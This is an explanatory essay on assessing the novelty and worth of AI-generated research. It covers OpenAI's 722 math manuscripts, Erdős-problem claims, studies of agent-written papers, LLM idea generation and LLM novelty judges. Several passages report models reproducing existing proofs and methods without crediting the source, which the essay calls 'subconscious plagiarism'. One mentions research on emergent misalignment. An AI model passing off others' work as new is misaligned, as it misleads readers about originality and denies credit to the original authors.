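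On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by a model it hasn't released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results. A family can include consequences of a main result or alternative proofs of it, so 722 overstates the number of separate contributions. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 formalised results.

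Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign, and revised 14 others. The three came from the part of the collection without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), as we would expect if formal checking works, though three is a small number. For the formalised papers, the remaining question is mostly whether the results are worth having.

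For some results the answer seems to be an emphatic yes. The one that excited people most concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says that the function has no zeros where the real part of its input is greater than 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part of the input grows. OpenAI's manuscript claims to rule them out wherever the real part is greater than 7/8. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", which is among the highest honours in mathematics. His praise depends on the proof holding up, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* cautions that mathematicians haven't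 confirmed the headline claims.

The formula handles this result poorly. Bar-Hillel and Carnap's original measure gives every logical truth zero bits because it holds in all possible worlds, so the measure treats any deduction as worthless, however hard it was to find. Using readers' beliefs instead helps only a little. A number theorist who was already 95 percent sure that the zeta claim was true would get 0.07 bits from learning that it is. But she didn't expect a proof. If she had given the existence of one this year a probability of 1 percent, learning that there is one gives her 6.6 bits. The proof also passes the decision test, since she can now use the theorem in her own proofs instead of assuming it.

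Other results have a narrower appeal. A summary that thezvi reproduces describes new methods for multiplying matrices and whole numbers as theoretical improvements that aren't yet practical, but these methods could matter a great deal to people who study the limits of computation.

Most of the mathematicians' complaints are about what a reader gets from the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The column doesn't name the paper, so we can't tell whether it had a Lean proof. Tom's Hardware reports further complaints about nonsensical explanations, work that others had already done, and solutions that are hard to build on because nobody can see how the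 model reached them. More than two dozen Fields medallists had already made a broader objection in an open letter, warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the very purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

The medallists have a point, because a proof can teach a method as well as establish a theorem, and an unreadable proof teaches very little. But unlike the invented paper, an unreadable proof that Lean has checked still settles its question. Frankfurt's reply to Cohen also applies here, since some of these papers may be obscure because they are badly written, and others because the mathematics is new and difficult. In either case, mathematicians had already picked out many of the OpenAI model's problems as worth solving, an advantage that most research doesn't offer.

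### Honest papers that their reviewers rejected

In most machine learning research, the researchers have to decide for themselves what is worth claiming. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents handle this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

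One question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm for drops in the model's accuracy on new data, and the design had to exploit something special about how such models work. The other question was whether researchers can break an LLM's "persona" into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

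The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce the results. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better. Even so, the authors gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 and the persona paper 2, both clear rejections. Their reasons are a mixture of error and lack of substance:

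| Agent's paper | Errors and weak support | Lack of substance |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Concluded from a few failed signals that no internal signal could work; gave conflicting descriptions of its own detector | Confirmed what the reviewer already believed about those signals; recommended a detector much like published ones |
| Personas | Used five apparently hand-picked traits, with results that didn't extend to ten; left out a needed control | Didn't show what changing the weights could do that an existing method couldn't |

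Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow, which is a separate fault. Another criticism of the persona paper belongs in both categories. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. That count could easily rise without much else changing. The numbers may be accurate, but readers learn very little from a test that the method could hardly fail.

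It helps to ask what would be left of a paper if its errors were corrected. The TabPFN paper's worst mistake was the leap from "these signals failed" to "no signal can succeed". Without it, the paper would report only that these signals failed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, wrote that he knew from his own experience. That might still save a newcomer some time. Nguyen also said that the extra experiments he requested on real data would not raise his score unless the paper offered a genuinely new detection method. He was willing to reconsider if the authors clarified which detector they had used, but he wanted them to present the result as a baseline finding, because an earlier method would beat it. That correction would therefore have left the paper claiming even less. By contrast, David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, said that good answers to his questions would raise his score.

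Africa also found one result surprising. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on narrow harmful material can make it misbehave much more widely, which they called emergent misalignment. The agent trained a model only on the *style* of such material, and the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. Africa thought this significant because it went against what people now expect, though he noted that they would have assumed it by default before the earlier finding. His reason fits the idea that how much a result tells readers depends on what they expect.

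The agents' logs show how their papers lost so much content. Both agents began with reasonable and fairly ambitious hypotheses, similar to the human authors' early ideas. They tested these on small or artificial datasets, dropped them quickly when the results were poor, and moved on to something safer. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. Repeated over several days, these changes had the same effect as the hedging described at the start of this section. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honesty but said it sometimes overstated its limitations.

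When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, they again got underpowered experiments and no novel contribution. But the sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, and Africa complained that the persona paper "misses the point of our paper", which an ordinary reviewer could not have said. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their group were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The task may also have encouraged empty papers, since the agents had to submit something and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

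## Existing results in new words

Viet Nguyen could tell that the agent's detector in the TabPFN paper resembled published ones because he had worked on the same question. An outsider might have taken it for a new method. A claim can be precise, correct and surprising to most people but add nothing to what specialists know, because somebody published it years ago.

### Copying, rediscovery and restatement

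Some authors copy another paper's sentences. Others describe its method or argument in new words, which is idea-level plagiarism if they don't credit the source. Rediscovery isn't plagiarism, because the later author reaches the result independently. But in all these cases, specialists who know the earlier paper gain little from the later one.

A survey or a simpler proof also covers known results, but it does so openly and gives readers something extra. Wouter van Doorn, a customer-service worker who solves mathematical problems in his spare time, told Quanta Magazine for *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* that he digests ideas from LLMs, then simplifies and generalises them. He says the resulting proofs are easier for other people to read.

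The simplest plagiarism software splits a document into short runs of words and looks for the same runs in earlier texts. This catches copied sentences but can miss paraphrases. For example, these two sentences both describe the schedule in the invented paper, but they share no run of three words: "The learning rate starts high and falls along half a cosine wave" and "Training steps shrink from their maximum to their minimum, following a cosine over half its period." An LLM can quickly rewrite a whole paper this way.

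Journals already receive papers that present existing results in new words. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, a journal editor describes more than 20 manuscripts that closely followed the structure, methods and tables of published studies but had "abnormally low text similarity" to them. Slashdot's *Journals Infiltrated With 'Copycat' Papers That Can Be Written By AI* relays a *Nature* report on researchers who found more than 400 copycat papers in 112 journals. The researchers also showed that AI-generated biomedical studies could get past publishers' plagiarism checks, but their count doesn't show how many of the copycat papers were AI-generated.

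### How an LLM loses the source

An LLM can also reproduce someone's idea without anyone intending to plagiarise. During training, the model can learn the steps of an argument without reliably learning who made it. A user who later asks a question that the argument answers may get the argument without a citation.

This happened to two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who describe it in a section of the collection *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). They were studying cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all linked to one another. A "check" counts how many of a clique's links belong to some fixed set, and the clique fails the check if the count is odd. They asked how many checks are needed so that every clique on $n$ points fails at least one.

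After several wrong arguments, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave researchers an elegant and correct proof that the answer to their problem is at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$, or half of $n$ rounded down. They then found a construction showing that this many is enough. They had been curious about the problem for years and were excited until they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same bound nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof as GPT-5's. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version, whether it knew anything about the problem, it named Alon's paper. They knew what to look for by then, but asking a model for earlier work is also a different request from asking it for a proof.

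True rediscovery is harder to establish, because someone has to rule out a hidden source. Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, tried to rule one out in the same collection. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that lowers the value of a function step by step. The paper is about which step sizes guarantee that each step lowers the value by no more than the step before. The first version proved this for step sizes up to $1/L$, where $L$ measures how quickly the function's slope can change, and showed that it can fail for step sizes above $1.75/L$. The second version, which was already online, extended the guarantee to $1.75/L$.

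GPT-5 Pro reached $1.5/L$. The paper was too recent to be in its training data, Bubeck found no web searches in the model's reasoning log, and the proof differed from the one in the paper's second version. The model therefore probably found the result independently, but it was no use to specialists, who already had a better result.

### Experts told to presume plagiarism

A reviewer can rate a paper as original simply because its idea sounds new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to presume that each LLM-generated research document was plagiarised and to look for its source. The experts then scored 50 documents from 1 to 5 for similarity to existing research. A 1 meant that the document seemed completely new, a 4 that it borrowed a significant part of its method, and a 5 that its method matched an existing one step for step.

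Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the researchers who wrote the supposed source papers to check the matches. These researchers confirmed the matches for 12 of the 50 documents (24 percent). Including unverified claims raises the total to 18 documents (36 percent). Most of the others also resembled earlier work to some degree. The plagiarised documents didn't acknowledge their sources.

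Turnitin, the widely used text-matching service, detected none of the plagiarism, as one would expect if the wording was new. OpenScholar also detected none, which is more worrying because it uses an LLM to search scientific papers and answer questions about them, so it can in principle recognise an idea described in different words.

The instruction to presume plagiarism probably made the experts search harder, but may also have made them too ready to see a match. Checking with the source authors helps with this, although people can be quick to recognise their own ideas in other people's work. The experts must also have missed some sources, since 13 people can't know every paper. The 24 percent figure isn't evidence that AI systems plagiarise more than people do. Testing that would require equally suspicious experts to search for the sources of human papers.

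Deciding when resemblance becomes plagiarism is also partly a matter of judgement. A blog post by the Intelligent Systems Group (2025), a university research group, discusses a *Nature* feature in which the researcher Byeongjun Park described an AI-generated manuscript whose methods closely resembled his own. He didn't think it was similar enough to be plagiarism.

### A familiar technique classed as new

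An AI research agent could do this kind of search before it writes anything. The original version of the AI Scientist can send up to ten queries to Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and gets up to ten results for each. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea "novel" and carries on.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested this check with GPT-4o as the underlying model. They asked for ways to cut the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products, and supplied two starting ideas. The system added ten more and labelled all twelve novel. One was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a standard method that trains a model on one small batch of data at a time. Micro-batching splits each batch into smaller pieces, and engineers already knew it well. Another was adaptive learning rates, which Beel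 and colleagues had supplied knowing that the idea was old.

They blame the system's reliance on matching keywords instead of understanding the papers it finds. This plausibly explains why it misses techniques that go by several names, but it can't be the whole explanation. The other starting idea was "e-fold cross-validation", a recent way of saving energy when testing a model. The system wrote a paper about it without citing any of the earlier work, although Semantic Scholar listed papers that used exactly that term.

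The test covered only one topic and one dataset, and Beel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ideas might have been new within recommender systems. The check had also rejected a few ideas in earlier trials.

This study and Gupta and Pruthi's both first appeared in February 2025, and their findings apply to the systems they tested. Two 2026 studies of newer systems are related but don't repeat the search for sources. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) argues that agents working in several stages are less prone to plagiarism than a single prompt, but its evidence is six experts' novelty ratings. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), LLMs judged whether each AI-generated idea had a research question or method absent from the five papers it started from. Three LLMs all gave the same answer for 74 percent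 of the research questions and 77.6 percent of the methods. That agreement is fairly good, but an idea absent from those five papers may well appear in another paper.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website, which lists 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that "open" on this site roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

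eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how a series of posts in October 2025 lost sight of this. On 12 October Bubeck wrote that GPT-5 Pro was superhuman at literature search and had "solved" problem 339, in quotation marks, by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years before. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then reported ten problems that had been "listed as open", along with partial progress on eleven others. Finally Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom objected, as The Decoder reports, and Weil deleted the post. The solutions were in existing papers.

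Mehtaab Sawhney, who worked on the search with Sellke, told Scientific American that when he entered his first problem, ChatGPT "just told me there was a reference". The model gave the source in this case, and a person made the false claim of novelty. Some critics therefore overcorrected, including Olson (2025), who wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

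The search itself was valuable, since finding existing results can help mathematicians decide whether a problem is worth working on. Some of the papers were very hard to find. Bubeck and colleagues describe a 1984 paper that settles problem 515 by proving a more general result. It uses different vocabulary and doesn't mention Erdős or his problem. The solution to problem 1043 was in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in a separate paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For part of problem 750, GPT-5 found a result about a slightly different question and supplied the short step connecting the two.

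Models have since solved some of the problems themselves. One is number 728, for which *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports no earlier solution in the literature. Another is the much more important unit distance problem, to which an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine.

Mistakes about novelty went on after October. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced an AI solution to problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977. Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on the 700 problems then listed as open. Of the 200 answers that people could clearly grade, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but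 answered a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 break down as follows:

| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Gave the first known solution | 2 |
| Gave the first known solution to part of a problem | 2 |
| Gave a correct solution that people later found in the literature | 4 |
| Found a published solution | 5 |

The count of new solutions fell from nine to four because people found earlier work, not because of errors in the mathematics. Searching for earlier work was the slowest part of the project, and formal proof checking can't help with it. The team found no sign in the logs that Aletheia had looked up the four solutions in the third row, but it may have absorbed them in training, a danger that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

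In their experience, human results are very rarely redundant in this way. They suspect that AI results are redundant so often because the solutions are too simple for a mathematician to have bothered announcing them. One of the four was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the mathematical olympiad.

### Most research recombines old ideas

People also build almost everything out of existing parts, so it may seem unfair to criticize AI for doing the same. According to the Intelligent Systems Group, the AI Scientist's developers similarly argued that many of the overlaps critics had found were citations of a kind that human authors often leave out too. Recombination can also be excellent research. The unit distance counterexample depends on existing tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had managed to apply to this problem before.

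The objection is right that a paper can reuse old ideas and still have value, but its authors should credit what they took and say what they changed. Barreto, who helped to obtain the solution to problem 728, stresses that its argument closely follows earlier human ones, so readers know where the method came from and also get an answer that apparently nobody had. Without this credit, the answer would be just as useful, but readers would overestimate how much of the method was new, and the earlier mathematicians would lose recognition. A paper that gives full credit and changes nothing is honest, but it adds something only if it explains or organises the old work better. Human authors often omit citations too, but that doesn't excuse the omission.

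The invented paper has neither the credit nor the difference. Its equation leaves the weight $w(t)$ unspecified, but the schedule its authors actually use has

$$w(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the total number of training steps. Putting this into their equation gives

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

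which is the usual formula for cosine decay. An expert using Gupta and Pruthi's scale would have to give the paper a 5. But text-matching software would find nothing if the authors wrote their own sentences, and a keyword search for "harmonic rate modulation" would find no earlier paper on it. The authors may have copied the schedule or honestly reinvented it, and a reader can't tell which. They could credit cosine decay in one sentence, but they have no difference from it to report.

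## Inflated novelty

Many authors have a real difference from earlier work to report, but describe it as larger than their paper shows. They can inflate novelty this way without writing a false sentence, because "novel" can refer to several kinds of newness and readers have to guess which one the authors mean.

### Kinds of novelty

Suppose a researcher proposes to join two known techniques. One is query decomposition, which splits a hard question into simpler ones, and the other is retrieval, in which an LLM looks up documents before answering. An expert reviewer who saw a proposal like this wrote that both parts were well studied, but that if nobody had combined them the idea was "reasonably novel". That is only one of the things "novel" can mean:

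- *Combination*: nobody has put these known parts together before.
- *Method*: at least one part works in a way that nobody has described.
- *Finding*: researchers learn something they didn't know, perhaps by a completely familiar method.
- *Importance*: the difference changes what people in the field can do or ought to believe.

An author can achieve one of these and claim another. The researcher above has achieved novelty of combination. If they call the work "a new paradigm for question answering" in the abstract, they also claim a new method and great importance. A new finding would require more, such as evidence that splitting the question makes retrieval worse.

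Combining known parts is normal, even for experts. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, sorts each submitted experiment by its most original part. Of the human experts' submissions, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined published components essentially unchanged, and 8 percent altered the structure of a component. None contained a newly invented component. These experiments were for set tasks, so the percentages may not apply to published papers, but they suggest that a modest description such as "we combine A with B" is often accurate.

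The invented paper's "novel framework" has none of the four kinds of novelty.

### Proposals that sounded new

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked whether experts would find an LLM's ideas as novel as those of other experts. All the ideas were about prompting, the wording of instructions to get better answers from an LLM. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, and paid each $300 to write one idea within ten days. Their AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, discarded the duplicates, and ranked the roughly 200 that remained. An LLM then rewrote every proposal in the same style to disguise its origin, and 79 experts reviewed the proposals blind.

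The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI system chose from a large pool, while each person contributed one idea. The result is therefore better evidence about these two procedures for producing proposals than about how original people and LLMs can be.

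Some AI ideas may also have seemed new because their methods were described too vaguely to match easily to earlier work. One reviewer of an AI proposal with a step called "Constellation Formation" asked, "how do we do the weighted sum?" Even a clear idea may seem new only because the reader doesn't know where it came from, as with the borrowed ideas that Gupta and Pruthi's experts traced to their sources.

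The human ideas were often easier to compare with existing work. One reviewer noted that a proposal differed from an existing technique, program-of-thought, only by an extra step in which the LLM decides whether to use code. Making the overlap this clear probably lowers a proposal's score. Across the study, a proposal's overall score had a correlation of 0.73 with its novelty score but only 0.10 with its feasibility score, so reviewers seem to have rewarded ideas that sounded new and given little weight to whether anyone could carry them out.

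### The same ideas after execution

The next step was to carry them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them a human or an AI idea on a topic they had chosen. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. (Si and colleagues dropped one further idea because it was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method.) Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects. The average scores out of 10 were:

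| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and ended lower. But there were only 19 human and 24 AI projects, and none of the final differences is significant when each project counts once. Some become significant if every review is treated as independent, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

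Before there were results, reviewers often assumed the ideas would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, reviewers could see whether the method worked, and they also noticed weak comparison methods, missing analyses and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned at the proposal stage. An AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" sounded like a new kind of system, but it did little better than the obvious alternative of prompting the model to be empathetic.

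In six AI ideas, the executors also replaced planned evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic ones to save time and money. This explains only a small part of the fall in scores, because the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' when Si and colleagues left those six out.

The drop in novelty scores is the strangest result, because the methods hadn't changed and whether somebody has already published a method doesn't depend on whether it works. A finished paper may describe the method concretely enough for a reviewer to recognise similar existing methods. Disappointing results may also lower every score, even for qualities unrelated to the results. The reviewers also changed between the two studies. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, but each is a reason not to trust a novelty score given to a proposal.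 For most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) objects that execution tests the researcher's skill as well as the idea. That is true in general, but here reviewers scored both groups almost identically on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Executors did spend less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas.

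Both studies used a model from 2024 and looked only at prompting, so ideas from current models might hold up better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares newer models' proposals with papers from 2026, and has blinded reviewers rate feasibility and expected success separately from contribution. The separate ratings should make it easier to spot an idea that sounds original but probably won't work. This method takes far less than 100 hours of labour per idea, but it again relies on reviewers' predictions.

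### LLMs as judges of novelty

An AI research agent can produce far more ideas than experts have time to read, so developers often ask another LLM which ones are novel. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the best LLM judge agreed with experts 53.3 percent of the time about which ideas were good, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models have improved a lot since then, but newer tests are not very reassuring.

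Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, built their test from reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. They counted a submission as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth of its area. Their less novel examples were either submissions with the opposite record or ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced in one attempt, given only the name of a research area. Telling these extremes apart should be easier than judging the novelty of ordinary papers.

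Small changes in the question had large effects. In one version, the judge read that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and had to choose between them. Another version only asked which idea was novel. On pairs of one human and one AI idea, switching to the second version lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50 percent with ties counted as wrong, and changed its verdict on 55.8 percent of the pairs. Sternlicht and colleagues only assumed that the AI ideas were less novel, though a professor who checked 30 pairs agreed every time. The instability doesn't depend on that assumption, since two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

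More reasoning and access to related papers helped little. One judge first agreed with the human reviewers that an idea joining two concepts was novel. After it received a paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another case, the related papers led the judge to raise its rating of an idea it had called "a broad composition of known components". The judge seems to have had no consistent standard for how much novelty of combination should count. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) suggests checking a proposal claim by claim, which at least makes a judge identify which part is supposed to be new.

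When Sternlicht and colleagues used LLM judges to compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing the prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. This sensitivity to the prompt matters for anyone who claims to have built a more creative AI system.

LLM judges also seem to favour generated ideas. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, gave models the background papers behind a published study and asked for five research questions. They then compared the best of GPT-5.5's five with the question the study's authors had pursued, in 50 cases. Two LLM judges and two human experts, all using the same scale, scored how non-obvious each question was:

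| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts said that many of the generated questions were worded like gaps in the literature but were narrow and tied to the background papers. The authors' questions came from published studies that were among the most cited in their fields, so they were a demanding standard, and an expert who recognised one may have rated it higher. The experts agreed only 60 percent of the time. Still, Gemini's 82 percent and the first expert's 14 percent seem unlikely to measure the same quality.

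*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested LLMs on ideas that people had already rated. The LLMs consistently tried to find something novel in an idea, even when there was nothing. Their arguments were often similar to the human ones, so a developer who read only the explanations could easily have trusted the LLMs' scores.

### Counting unusual combinations of references

Another approach avoids opinions altogether and measures novelty of combination from a paper's reference list. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, applied it to 17.9 million papers. It treats each journal as a stand-in for a topic and works like this:

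1. Take every pair of references in every paper published in a given year, and count how often each two journals occur together. This is the observed count.
2. Shuffle the citations at random many times, keeping the number that each paper gives and receives and their spread over time. The average count for the two journals is the expected count, and its spread is the standard deviation. Popular journals have higher expected counts, because they meet more often by chance.
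3. Compute a score for each pair of journals:

$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

4. For each paper, collect the scores of all its pairs. The median shows how conventional its references mostly are, and the 10th percentile shows whether it has some unusual pairs.

Suppose papers cite two journals together 3 times, when shuffling gives an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. Then

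$$z = \frac{3 - 12}{3} = -3$$

and the pair is much rarer than chance. In the real data for 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a familiar partner, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Uzzi and colleagues then found that papers with highly conventional references plus some unusual pairs were the most likely to rank in the top 5 percent by citations after eight years. Of these papers, 9.11 percent did so, compared with 5.82 percent of highly conventional papers without unusual pairs, 5.33 percent of less conventional papers with them, and 2.05 percent of papers with neither feature. This doesn't show that the unusual pairs caused the citations.

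But random recombination also scores as unusual. Scientists usually cite related journals together, so unrelated journals are cited together less often in real papers than in shuffled ones. A program that chose references at random would mostly produce unrelated pairs, which have negative scores. If it added one more paper citing the two journals in the example, the observed count would rise to 4 and the score would rise only to about −2.7. The formula doesn't account for whether there was a reason to combine the two topics.

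The measure would be easy to manipulate. Suppose the invented paper cites 18 machine learning papers and, for no reason, two on soil chemistry. Its 20 references make 190 pairs, and 36 of them, or 19 percent, join soil chemistry to machine learning. If those pairs are rarer than expected by chance, the 10th percentile falls below zero, while the other pairs probably keep the median high. The paper would then belong to the group with the best citation record.

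Journals are also imperfect stand-ins for topics. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) describes a study with a related measure in which *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, which publish on almost everything, accounted for 9.4 percent of all atypical combinations. A paper with a surprising finding about a familiar question may also cite only conventional references. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) concludes that peer review is still the only generally recognised way to assess novelty across disciplines.

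### Calling the work novel

Authors can also just say their work is new and important. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, tracked 139 promotional adjectives in 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Between 1985 and 2020, 130 of the adjectives became more common.

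Papers also came to use more promotional language. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* found at least one promotional adjective in 67 percent of abstracts from 1985 and 93 percent from 2020. These figures probably overstate the growth in boasting, because the words that increased most include "robust" and "systematic", which can simply describe a method. The same study reports that 138 of the 139 adjectives also became more common in the NIH's funding announcements, so applicants may partly have been copying the funder. Researchers may then reuse the wording of a successful application in the resulting paper, as *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* suggests.

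These trends are measured only up to 2020, so LLMs can't have caused them. The trends also can't show whether authors have become more or less boastful since they began writing with LLMs, which may have picked up a boastful style from this kind of text.

Millar and colleagues looked only at successful applications, so their study can't show whether promotional adjectives helped the applications succeed. For published papers, the title of *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* states the main result, and such papers also get more public attention. Strong words may attract readers, or authors with strong results may feel entitled to use them. In either case, citations and news coverage measure attention, which an overstated abstract can win without much substance.

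## Mathiness, speculation and unexplained gains

A paper with no promotional adjectives can still seem to offer more than it does. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes four habits that have this effect: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to find out where improvements come from, using mathematics to impress, and choosing misleading words.

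Lipton and Steinhardt wrote the paper for a debate workshop and don't claim that it is balanced. They took most of their examples from established researchers and from their own work, partly to avoid singling out students. They also say that a paper with one of these habits isn't necessarily bad, and some of their examples are among the most useful papers in the field.

### Speculation that readers took for an explanation

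Researchers often have a hunch about why a method works before they can test it. Lipton and Steinhardt support publishing the hunch but object when researchers present it in the same tone as their results, because readers then treat the hunch as established. Their main example is the explanation published with batch normalization, now a standard technique for training neural networks.

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and training usually feeds in examples a small batch at a time. Batch normalization takes the values $x$ that one unit in a layer produces across a batch, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. It then rescales the result using two numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, that the network learns during training:

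$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

If a unit produces 2, 4 and 6 for three examples, the normalized values $\hat{x}$ are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. (The full formula includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

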